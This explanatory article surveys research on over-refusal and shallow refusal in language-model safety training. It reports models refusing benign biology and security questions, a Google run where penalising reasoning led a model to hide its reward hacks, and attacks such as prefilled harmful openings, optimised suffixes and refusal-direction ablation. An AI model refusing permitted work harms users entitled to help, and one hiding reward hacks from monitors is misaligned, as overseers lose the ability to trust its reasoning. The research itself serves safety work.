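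An average over all users can hide a high refusal rate in one field. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safety classifiers passed flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as reporting that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no such fallback. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8 percent of its benchmark tasks, mostly science questions, and that another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

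Developers' models also differ widely in how often they refuse biology prompts. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave many models the same biological research prompts, which ranged from benign to dual-use, meaning the answer could serve research or do harm. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6 percent of them, while Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9 percent. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests.

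These rates don't measure how much of the over-refusal comes from refusal triggers. A company may decide to block a whole area of biology because it would rather turn away some researchers than help one attacker, and its model will refuse harmless questions as intended. Matched pairs of requests, like the two about the filing cabinet, could help distinguish such a policy from a shortcut, but only where the developer has published which of the two the model should answer.

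## Shortcuts that form during reinforcement learning of reasoning models

Reinforcement learning can also make a model refuse harmless requests, even though it scores the model's own responses instead of giving it refusals to copy. Some of the most detailed measurements come from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. If a user asks how to get through a neighbour's front door, such a model might note that the house belongs to someone else and consider what the user could want before refusing. Developers hope this reasoning makes the model better at judging intent, but a reward for the finished response doesn't measure whether the reasoning determined the answer.

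In *DeShortcut-Align*, from September 2026, Liu and colleagues multiply two scores:

$$R_{\mathrm{total}}=R_{\mathrm{judge}}\times R_{\mathrm{format}}$$

GPT-4o assigns $R_{\mathrm{judge}}$, which is high when the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. $R_{\mathrm{format}}$ is 1 if the reasoning sits between the right tags and the text is coherent, and 0 otherwise. A model whose refusal is triggered as soon as it reads "locked", and which then writes a few sensible sentences in support, can get full marks, as can a model that infers that the user is planning a burglary.

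### Three phases

Liu and colleagues plotted a model's reward, its over-refusal, the size of its training loss and its template gap during ordinary reinforcement learning. The chat template is the set of markers and standard instructions around a user's message, and the template gap is how much less often the model resists harmful requests without it.

During the first 40 steps (only about 320 prompts, at eight per step), the reward, over-refusal and the template gap all rose quickly. Liu and colleagues infer that the model first linked refusal to the template. Between steps 40 and 100, the gap narrowed and the reward stayed near its maximum, but over-refusal kept rising. They interpret this as the model starting to rely more on sensitive words when refusing. After step 100, the reward levelled off near 1 and the loss shrank sharply, which left little signal to correct either habit.

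### How an easy cue starves the intended feature

Liu and colleagues use two ideas from earlier research on neural networks to explain this order. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple features before complicated ones. Gradient starvation happens when a feature learned early fits the data so well that almost no gradient remains for learning the others.

A toy model with two features shows both. Let $s$ be 3 if a request contains an alarming word and −3 if it doesn't, and let $c$ be 1 if the intent is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The word has the larger values because it is easy to detect, while intent is a fainter signal. The model refuses with probability $\sigma(z)$, where $z=w_S s+w_C c$. In the training data, every harmful request contains the word and no harmless request does. Starting from zero, the weights then grow in proportion to

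$$\Delta w_S\propto 3\,\sigma(-m),\qquad \Delta w_C\propto\sigma(-m),\qquad m=3w_S+w_C$$

where $m$ is the margin in favour of the right decision. The weight on the word grows three times as fast and also multiplies a value three times as large, so the word always supplies nine-tenths of the margin.

When $m$ reaches 4, the model makes the right decision 98 percent of the time. The word contributes 3.6 of that margin and intent only 0.4. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018, so the updates are 28 times smaller. If a student asks how an old exploit worked, the score is 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2, and the model refuses 96 percent of the time. More training on the same data doesn't help, because the ratio between the word's contribution and intent's stays at nine to one.

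If every training request contains the word and half of them are harmless, the updates to $w_S$ cancel, so the model can reach the same margin only by raising $w_C$ to 4. It then refuses the student about 2 percent of the time. The toy model learns from labels, but the training signal in GRPO can run out in the same way once every response to a prompt earns the maximum reward.

Liu and colleagues use a different linear model, in which the noise in the gradient $g$ matters:

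$$\mathrm{SNR}(g)=\frac{\|\mathbb{E}(g)\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathrm{Var}(g))}$$

A cue that hardly varies between examples gives a steady gradient with a high signal-to-noise ratio, so training adjusts the weight on that cue first. Refusals are nearly all alike, so such a cue can remove almost all the error. In mathematics, the right answers vary too much for such a cue to predict them, and the model has to learn more to reduce the remaining error.

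They describe this analysis as heuristic, not a proof, and it fits the template much better than it fits alarming words. A nearly constant cue can only teach a model to refuse every request. An alarming word is a useful cue because it appears in some requests and not in others, and their analysis leaves out this variation.

### Blocking both cues

Their method first looks for the words that most affect refusal. It masks one token of a harmful request at a time and measures how much the model's probability of its final refusal changes:

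$$\mathrm{TSS}(x_i)=\Big|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde x^{(i)},y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big|$$

Here $\tilde x^{(i)}$ is the request without token $i$, and $A$ is the set of positions in the final refusal. The researchers average this sensitivity score over three versions of the template. They hold the written reasoning fixed, so the score misses any influence a word has through the reasoning.

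GPT-4o then writes a harmless request using the most sensitive tokens (up to 15), and DeepSeek-R1 answers it. These pairs are added to the training data, much like the matched examples Xue and colleagues used to counter refusal triggers.

The last stage deals with the template. The researchers stop the model from attending to the template tokens and train it to give the same safe response without them:

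$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cf}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid X_{\mathrm{cf}})$$

where $X_{\mathrm{cf}}$ is the input with its template hidden. During reinforcement learning, they apply this loss only to responses with a safety score above 0.8.

The table gives results, in percent, for the 7B and 14B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. The rates for harmful requests, with and without the template, are averages over three benchmarks, and the over-refusal rates are averages over three others. The last column averages scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

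| Model and training | Resists harm, with template | Resists harm, without | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before safety training | 46.4 | 45.2 | 1.7 | 67.7 |
| 7B, supervised | 90.2 | 77.4 | 48.7 | 62.1 |
| 7B, supervised with method | 86.1 | 82.5 | 33.7 | 62.8 |
| 7B, GRPO | 99.9 | 93.4 | 74.3 | 63.9 |
| 7B, GRPO with method | 97.1 | 93.4 | 31.0 | 65.8 |
| 14B, before safety training | 60.9 | 62.2 | 3.0 | 74.8 |
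| 14B, supervised | 95.4 | 87.8 | 45.0 | 67.5 |
| 14B, supervised with method | 88.6 | 84.7 | 22.7 | 70.3 |
| 14B, GRPO | 99.5 | 87.9 | 42.3 | 73.9 |
| 14B, GRPO with method | 95.0 | 91.3 | 20.3 | 76.6 |

Liu and colleagues say that the method reduces template dependence by up to 72 percent and over-refusal by more than 58 percent. The 72 percent figure is for supervised tuning of the 7B model, where the gap fell from 12.8 to 3.6 points. Under GRPO, the gap fell by 44 percent at 7B and 68 percent at 14B. The over-refusal figure is for GRPO at 7B, and over-refusal fell by 52 percent at 14B.

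Over-refusal fell sharply in every comparison. The smaller template gap is less impressive, because the gap also narrows when a model becomes less resistant with the template. That is the only reason it narrowed in the 7B model trained with GRPO, where resistance stayed at 93.4 percent without the template and dropped by almost three points with it. In the supervised 14B model, both rates fell. Only the supervised 7B model and the 14B model trained with GRPO became clearly safer without the template.

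The sensitivity score also explains only part of the reduction in over-refusal. In supervised tuning of a 7B model, without the template stage, adding harmless requests built around the most sensitive words cut over-refusal from 48.7 to 28.0 percent. Using randomly chosen words instead cut it to 35.3 percent, but weakened safety more.

### What the training curves can establish

The template gap can rise and fall without the model switching from one cue to another. The model may learn a single rule throughout that takes longer to carry over to a format it never saw in training. Suppose a model initially resists half of all harmful requests with or without the template. After 40 steps it resists 95 percent with the template and 70 percent without it, and after 100 steps it resists 99 and 92 percent. The gap goes from 0 to 25 to 7 points.

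Over-refusal is also weak evidence of a second phase, since it was already rising in the first. The rise could mean that the model was becoming more willing to refuse anything that sounds sensitive. The paper describes harmless training prompts only as part of its own method, so the standard run may have had none. If so, the reward did not discourage unnecessary refusals.

The loss curve is also easy to misread, because the advantages within a group add up to zero in GRPO. The policy part of the loss, as Liu and colleagues write it, therefore starts each batch at zero however large its gradient is. The reward close to 1 is better evidence that the signal ran out. The researchers repeated supervised tuning with three random seeds but report no repeats for the reinforcement learning curves.

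Their test with paired requests is stronger evidence of a cue shortcut. They took 150 harmful requests and had GPT-4o write a harmless counterpart to each that kept the sensitive words. The 7B model trained with standard GRPO resisted 98.7 percent of the harmful requests, but also failed to help fully with 94.7 percent of the harmless ones. With the method, that failure rate fell to 32.7 percent. However, the requests in each pair share a topic as well as the sensitive words, and the test counts unwarranted warnings as refusals. The test also used finished models, so it can't be used to determine when the behavior formed.

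The best evidence that the two cues compete comes from removing one stage of the method at a time. When Liu and colleagues added the harmless requests but left out the template stage, over-refusal fell from 74.3 to 28.7 percent, but the template gap rose from 6.5 to 12.9 points. When the words became less useful, the model apparently relied more on the template. With the template stage alone, the gap fell to 2.6 points, but over-refusal didn't rise in response and stayed about the same, at 70 percent.

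This supports the idea of competing shortcuts, but not the particular order or the step numbers. To establish those, researchers would have to vary the words and the template separately in the same requests, at many points during training. Liu's curves also do not show which training pressures cause a trait to become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general tool, a formal framework for measuring the effects of those pressures.

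### Rewarding a detour through harmful thoughts

Harmless examples change which requests a model refuses, but the reward still doesn't require the answer to depend on the reasoning. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, suspect that the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models, including Olmo 3 7B and GPT-OSS-20B. The reasoning mostly stayed safe, and when it became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. This shows that the models rarely recovered from harmful reasoning, but it is weaker evidence of a rubber stamp, because the same pattern would appear if the reasoning determined the answer.

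Their remedy rewards the model for pursuing a harmful line of thought and then giving a safe answer. On harmful prompts, the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ have separate rewards:

$$r_h(z)=\min\big(\mathrm{harm}(z),\,0.3\big),\qquad r_s(y)=1-\mathrm{harm}(y)$$

An automated moderation tool supplies the harm scores, and the cap of 0.3 limits how much the model gains from extreme reasoning. On harmless prompts, the model gets a reward for being helpful.

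When Kim and Kumar simply added the two rewards, the answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. The reasoning became less harmful when they skipped updates on responses whose answers were already fully safe.

A single total gives the model too little information, because very different responses can get the same score. Safe reasoning followed by a safe answer scores 0 + 1 = 1, and harmful reasoning followed by a somewhat harmful answer can score 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. In the version that worked, the advantage for reasoning tokens is based only on $r_h$, and the advantage for answer tokens is based only on $r_s$. The update can then reinforce the reasoning in the second response while discouraging its answer.

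This also addresses the shortage of recoveries in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the model often writes something harmful first. Only harm in the answer counts against the model, so the reasoning can't take it past the harm horizon.

Kim and Kumar's resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on their combined measure of resistance to attacks and compliance with harmless requests. Models trained the same way scored 0.892 with a reward for the outcome alone and 0.910 with the summed rewards. The measure is a quadratic mean, which slightly favours uneven results, so a model with 1.0 and 0.8 gets 0.906, while one with 0.9 on both gets 0.900. A model that resisted every attack by refusing every request would get 0.707.

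They also replaced the start of each model's reasoning with several harmful sentences and rated the safety of the final answer on a scale where 1 is safest.

| Harmful prompts | SEAR-1.5B | Summed rewards | Outcome reward | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm | 0.901 | 0.894 | 0.869 | 0.610 |
| Fortress | 0.815 | 0.798 | 0.769 | 0.677 |

SEAR did best, but the model trained with an ordinary outcome reward had most of the same lead over Qwen3. Separating the rewards raised the scores by only 0.007 and 0.017 compared with summing them. The moderation tool that scored these answers also supplied the safety reward in training, which favours all three trained models over Qwen3.

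The method could create a new shortcut, in which the model recites harmful thoughts because training rewards them and then apologises. Kim and Kumar found that the reasoning stayed relevant to the prompt, and they argue that training on harmless prompts discourages this shortcut. But neither point shows that the harmful part of the reasoning helps the model judge intent. The reasoning can also be dangerous. In one of their examples, SEAR works through a blackmail plan before refusing to help, so a developer would have to hide that text from users.

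### A penalty on the reasoning itself

In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. This changed what the model wrote without improving what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the incident to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

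If the 26 percent increase applies to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned openly fell only from 89 to 80. The model's use of hacking vocabulary therefore fell much more than its open hacking did. In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop.

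This evidence comes from Google, a frontier developer, but the training run it analysed was small and not part of any production model. The incident also did not involve refusals. It resembles the refusal problem because the penalty depended on what the model wrote, and the model could avoid it by writing something else, just as a stock apology can satisfy a grader that checks for one. Kim and Kumar's method has a related weakness, since rewarding a model for harmful-sounding reasoning makes that reasoning less reliable evidence of why it refused.

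Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough to prevent this. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (CoT is short for chain of thought, the written reasoning) describes experiments in toy environments where researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated. The model stopped mentioning it in its reasoning too, even though the penalty applied only to the output.

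## What different training methods change inside the model

Chen and colleagues made a base model refuse by correcting only its final matrix, so a shortcut in a model's output may require very little change inside it. But ordinary training can alter every layer, so researchers have to look inside the finished models to see what it changed.

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called an activation. A direction is a fixed weighting of those numbers, and an activation can have more or less of it.

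### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a chat model's activations strongly governs whether it refuses. They identified the direction by comparing activations for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model with the direction strengthened declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The direction had these effects both in models that had learned to refuse through supervised tuning and in those that had learned through preference optimisation.

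Later work found that more than one direction in a model's activations can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing the model along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

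Training seems to change a model's refusal direction more than some of its other internal features. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their supervised and fully trained versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the locations that store simple facts barely moved and the direction that separates true from false statements stayed similar, but the refusal direction changed. The trained model's refusal direction worked in the base model, while the base model's had only a limited effect in the trained one. This fits Qi's finding that a base model will continue a refusal once it is given the opening words.

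### Three training methods in three model families

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The first was ordinary supervised tuning, and the second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), trains the model to imitate the preferred response and penalises it if the rejected response is too likely by comparison. ORPO resembles DPO but needs no reference model.

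The supervised versions used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so the researchers built 11,179 pairs from the safety dataset. The training data match only roughly, so ORPO may owe some of its results to seeing more safety examples. The Qwen runs may also have had a different starting point, because the paper describes all three models as base models but also calls Qwen3 8B a reasoning model with a thinking mode.

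To find the parts of a model that affect refusal, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful request, replaced one layer's activation with the activation from a harmless request, and measured how far the model moved towards complying. Let $L$ be the score of the likeliest refusal token minus the score of the likeliest compliance token. The effect of the replacement is

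$$\Delta=\frac{L_{\mathrm{patched}}-L_{\mathrm{harmful}}}{L_{\mathrm{harmless}}-L_{\mathrm{harmful}}}$$

Suppose $L$ is 3 for the burglary request and −5 for a request for a poem. If patching one layer lowers the burglary figure to 1, the effect is −2 divided by −8, or 0.25. A positive effect means the patched part normally supports refusal, and a negative one means it works against refusal.

The researchers did this with 256 pairs of requests, first for whole layers. Then, within the five layers that mattered most, they tested the MLPs, which process each token position separately, and the attention heads with the largest estimated effects.

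All nine trained models had their largest effects in late layers. Replacing the last layer's activation at the point where the answer begins must have the full effect under any training method, because that activation fully determines the next token. The individual components are therefore more informative. In the table, the harmful-answer rate comes from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that here included several kinds of jailbreak, and the over-refusal rate comes from XSTest.

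| Model and training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Components with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 34.3% | 59.6% | One attention head, against refusal (−0.33) |
| Llama, with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | The last layer's MLP, for refusal (+0.90) |
| Llama, ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | Several MLPs |
| Gemma, supervised | 31.0% | 36.0% | Many, with similar effects for refusal |
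| Gemma, with reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% | MLPs, one against refusal (−0.44) and one for it (+0.25) |
| Gemma, ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% | Many, with similar effects for refusal |
| Qwen, supervised | 7.4% | 62.4% | Late MLPs, for refusal |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 4.3% | 24.0% | One MLP, against refusal (−0.36) |
| Qwen, ORPO | 3.8% | 32.0% | Late MLPs, for refusal (up to +0.48) |

In all three model families, the refusal directions produced by supervised tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction produced by tuning with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, supervised tuning and ORPO both produced a direction that was strongest between about 60 and 85 percent of the way through the network and weaker afterwards. With reasoning, the direction grew gradually from layer to layer. Adding written reasoning therefore seems to have changed the internal computation more than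 switching from imitation to preferences did.

The model family mattered too. Qwen relied mostly on MLPs under every method, while in Llama the largest effect moved from an attention head to MLPs when the researchers added reasoning or preferences to the training. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* argues that some models concentrate refusal in one direction and others distribute it over many, and that the post-training recipe, not the architecture, determines where a model falls between the two. Gemma's results fit this claim better than Qwen's. But Nguyen and colleagues tested only one model per family, so they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining data.

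How widely a model distributes refusal across its components evidently doesn't determine how safe it is. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the supervised Llama and Gemma models were vulnerable to role play and similar tricks because effects were concentrated in attention heads. But their measurements show no such concentration in the supervised Gemma model, whose many components had similar effects. It still gave harmful answers 31 percent of the time, whereas the ORPO version had the same even pattern and gave none.

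The patching results also cover only the choice between a refusal token and a compliance token at the start of the answer. They can't show whether any of these models would stop after "Sure, here is how". The reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen normally write their reasoning before they refuse, and the researchers had to remove that text to identify the answers. This could account for some of the difference in those two models, but it is less likely to for Llama, which often refused direct requests without writing any reasoning.

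### The trilemma

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety training faces a trilemma. They want refusals that don't depend on a few components, safety that developers can strengthen without damaging general ability, and behaviour that small local edits can correct. None of the three methods achieved all three goals.

They tested the last two goals by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model generates text. In the supervised Llama model, steering towards refusal reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions from 35.5 percent to 0. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed. In the supervised Qwen model, steering at the layers where the refusal direction was strongest cut the rate of harmful answers to jailbreak prompts from 32.8 to 5.6 percent, but knowledge accuracy fell from 59 to 30 percent. Editing a single attention head had little effect on Gemma and made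 Llama repeat the word "I".

The experiments show that nine models each fell short in some way, but they don't establish that the goals conflict, as "trilemma" suggests. For tuning with reasoning, the drawback Nguyen and colleagues emphasise is longer output, which isn't one of the three goals. For ORPO it is over-refusal, but steering the Gemma version away from refusal lowered its over-refusal from 31.6 to 20.4 percent. Knowledge accuracy barely changed, and harmful answers rose only from 3.2 to 4.0 percent.

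Methods that Nguyen and colleagues didn't test might do better. They didn't combine preferences with reasoning, and they left out online reinforcement learning because a model that generates its own training responses would no longer share a dataset with the others. So their results don't show how PPO or GRPO changes refusal inside a model. They also don't show whether the same patterns appear in frontier models, which are far larger than 9 billion parameters.

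### Does localised mean superficial?

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) reports an even more concentrated effect. Chaudhury inserted activations from the tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much more the base model then favoured the responses people preferred. The middle layers accounted for most of the increase. A regression predicting the increase from the differences between the two models selected only layer 8 of 16.

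This is compatible with the late peaks that Nguyen and colleagues found. Chaudhury swapped activations between two models reading the same text and scored whole responses, while Nguyen and colleagues swapped them between two requests in one model and scored a single token choice.

Chaudhury's study is also weak evidence about refusal because its 80 pairs mixed helpfulness with harmlessness. Chaudhury also describes the tuned model as supervised in one place and DPO-trained in another. The regression method, LASSO, tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the rest, so a zero coefficient for layer 7 or 9 doesn't mean that the layer is irrelevant. The coefficient for layer 8 is negative, so larger differences there went with smaller gains.

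A refusal mechanism may not be superficial even if researchers can locate it precisely. Two models could both refuse whenever the same internal value exceeds 2. Earlier layers in the first model set that value to 4 when they work out that the user plans to enter someone else's home, while those in the second set it to 4 whenever the request contains the word "locked". If a researcher holds the value at zero, both models help a burglar, and if the researcher raises it above 2, both refuse even to write a poem. These experiments therefore can't distinguish a rich judgement of harm from a crude shortcut. To tell the models apart, the researcher has to leave the value alone and ask how a homeowner can get past their own locked door, which only the second model would refuse to answer.

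The refusal direction is a control point of this kind. Arditi and colleagues extracted it by comparing harmful requests, which the models nearly always refused, with harmless ones, which the models nearly always answered. Because harmfulness and refusal nearly always occurred together, the comparison can't show which of them the direction represents.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

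*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal by examining harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones they refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these requests clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers, the activations clustered by whether the model refused. A model could therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

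This could also help explain the template gap that Liu and colleagues measured, since Zhao, Huang and colleagues had noticed a similar effect. If the decision to refuse forms at the template markers, removing the markers could weaken refusal while leaving recognition of harm in place.

To test for causal effects, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", which is good evidence that this direction affects how the model assesses a request. Pushing along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". This result is harder to interpret, because a push towards refusal might make the model more likely to answer "No" regardless of its assessment.

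In a forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't refusing. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce refusal tokens, and that whether models represent the idea of declining is still an open question. A shallow effect like this would fit well with a shortcut in which the model learns to start its response with refusal words.

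Other work supports the separation between recognising harm and refusing. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), researchers disabled the components that carry out refusal and then greatly amplified the signal for recognising harm, but this didn't restore the refusals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal assessment of how harmful they were, and that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harm signal strong. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harm and refusal, though it reports that jailbreaks suppress both. It proposes fine-tuning that ties the two together.

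In these models, then, a shallow refusal mechanism can coexist with a fuller representation of harm. But a harm signal can itself be a shortcut based on surface cues. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reads ten categories of harm from the activation at the end of the prompt, with an average AUC of 0.937. The average is already 0.903 at the model's first block, before most of the processing, so much of the information probably comes from individual words.

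Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, show that scores for separating harmful from harmless prompts can be misleading. They extracted harm directions from 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the final model. The directions scored very well even near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing. Rewriting the test prompts in different vocabulary lowered some of the early scores from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. In a stricter test, where the harmless prompts kept the structure of the harmful ones, the untrained model scored close to chance and later checkpoints did better. So the model did learn something about harm beyond the wording of the original prompts, but an ordinary test would have suggested that it learned this much earlier than it did.

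The harm directions changed most between the base model and the supervised one, then changed little through DPO and into the final model. Supervised tuning also produced most of the drop in unsafe answers in the Olmo 3 measurements described earlier. Directions from post-training checkpoints affected refusal much more strongly than those from pretraining, which suggests that post-training tied an existing representation of harm more closely to refusal. Steering the final model towards harm could make it refuse nearly everything, but steering it away reduced refusals only modestly, so something besides the harm signal must also lead it to refuse.

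## Training signals that reach beyond the opening refusal

If a model recognises harm but refuses only at the start of a reply, it may need a training signal that applies later in the reply. Ordinary refusal data contain no replies that begin with "Sure, here is how" and then refuse, so the simplest correction is to write some and train on them.

### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues build a recovery example from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They start the reply with the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and train the model to continue with the refusal. For the burglary request, the result might be "Sure, here is how to get I cannot help with that." Developers have to construct this text because it is incoherent.

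The loss has one term for refusing and one for ordinary use:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

Here $x'$ is a harmless instruction and $y'$ is the original chat model's answer to it. The first term covers only the tokens of the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it ranges from 1 to 100. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 harmful requests. They applied this training to the finished Llama 2 7B chat model because its original training pipeline isn't public.

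The training raised the late part of the divergence curve, and behaviour changed with it. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Reply starts with 20 harmful tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
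| Optimised text added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The gains are large on the first three tests, as one would hope, because those tests closely resemble the training examples. The gains on the other tests are less complete but matter more, because the model had not trained on those attacks. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as "less effective against previously unseen attacks", which fits the 18 to 19 percent that remained in two of the tests.

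The model also kept more of its safety when Qi and colleagues later fine-tuned it on harmless tasks, though fine-tuning on harmful answers could still undo that safety.

General usefulness fell only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate dropped from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. But that benchmark consists of ordinary instructions, so it barely measures how a model handles harmless requests that sound alarming. In the experiments by Xue and colleagues, recovery examples made the same chat model refuse many more harmless requests.

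### A penalty for failing to recover

Young puts the missing signal into the objective itself. Let $R$ be a set of recovery tokens, such as "I" and "Sorry", and let $Q$ be a fixed distribution of partial harmful replies. At each position $t$, the model pays a penalty for the chance that its next token is not a recovery token:

$$\mu\,\gamma^{t-1}\Big(1-\pi_\theta(y_t\in R\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

The factor $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes the penalty weaker at later positions. Since the partial replies come from $Q$ rather than the model, the penalty also covers openings that the model almost never writes.

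Young then works out the best compromise between this penalty and the KL divergence from the base model. If the base model recovers with probability $p_0$ at some point past the harm horizon, the optimal model recovers with probability

$$P^*=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+b\Big),\qquad b=\mu\,\gamma^{t-1}$$

The penalty thus adds $b$ to the log-odds of recovery. A base chance of 0.01 has log-odds of about −4.6. Adding 3 raises the log-odds to −1.6, a chance of about 0.17, and adding 5 raises them to 0.4, a chance of about 0.60. The KL divergence at that position is 0.33 for the smaller shift and 2.09 for the larger one.

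If the chance of a recovery token stayed at 0.17 for ten tokens, the model would produce at least one about 84 percent of the time. But the discount makes the shift smaller at later tokens. With $\mu$ at 5 and $\gamma$ at 0.99, the shift is 5 at the first token, 3.0 at the 51st and 1.8 at the 101st, so a base chance of 0.01 becomes 0.60, 0.17 and 0.06. If the base model's chance is only one in a million, as it might be deep in a harmful answer, the shift has to be 13.8 to reach even odds. Young concedes that the penalty needed there may be impractically large.

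The formula computes the KL term on the same partial replies as the penalty. The full objective computes it on replies that the model writes itself, and Young notes in an appendix that this multiplies the shift by how much more common a partial reply is in $Q$ than in the model's own output. For an opening a hundred times as common in $Q$, a shift of 3 becomes 300, and the optimal model recovers almost every time. In theory, then, recovery adds very little to the KL term for a model that hardly ever starts with "Sure".

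Gradient descent may still have trouble optimizing the penalty. If $p$ is the current chance of recovery, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds has size $p(1-p)$ before weighting, which is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. The supervised loss on a recovery example, $-\log p$, has a gradient of size $1-p$, or 0.99. So the penalty's gradient is about a hundred times smaller when the model rarely recovers and most needs to change. Young offers the theory as a justification for recovery examples, but by this calculation the examples are a better way to start training than the penalty. Young hasn't tested the penalty on a real model.

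### Choosing the hardest partial replies

Recovery examples put the harmful text at the start of the reply, but *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that a model can go wrong anywhere in a reply, because it tends to continue what it has just written. The paper's remedy borrows from adversarial training, in which a model learns from the inputs it handles worst.

For each harmful request, Lyu and colleagues generate 32 partial replies in which the harm begins at different points. They score each one by how much the model favours continuing the harm over restarting a refusal:

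$$\Phi=\overline{\log\pi_\theta}(\text{harmful continuation})-\max_{j}\,\overline{\log\pi_\theta}(\text{refusal opening }j)$$

The bars mean averages per token, and the refusal openings are four stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry". The model then trains on recovering from the partial reply with the highest score, which is the hardest case. Which reply is hardest changes as the model improves.

The researchers compared this with further training on ordinary refusals and with training on recovery examples that always used 50 harmful tokens. The table shows failure rates, in percent, for the Llama 2 7B chat model after 25 and 100 harmful tokens.

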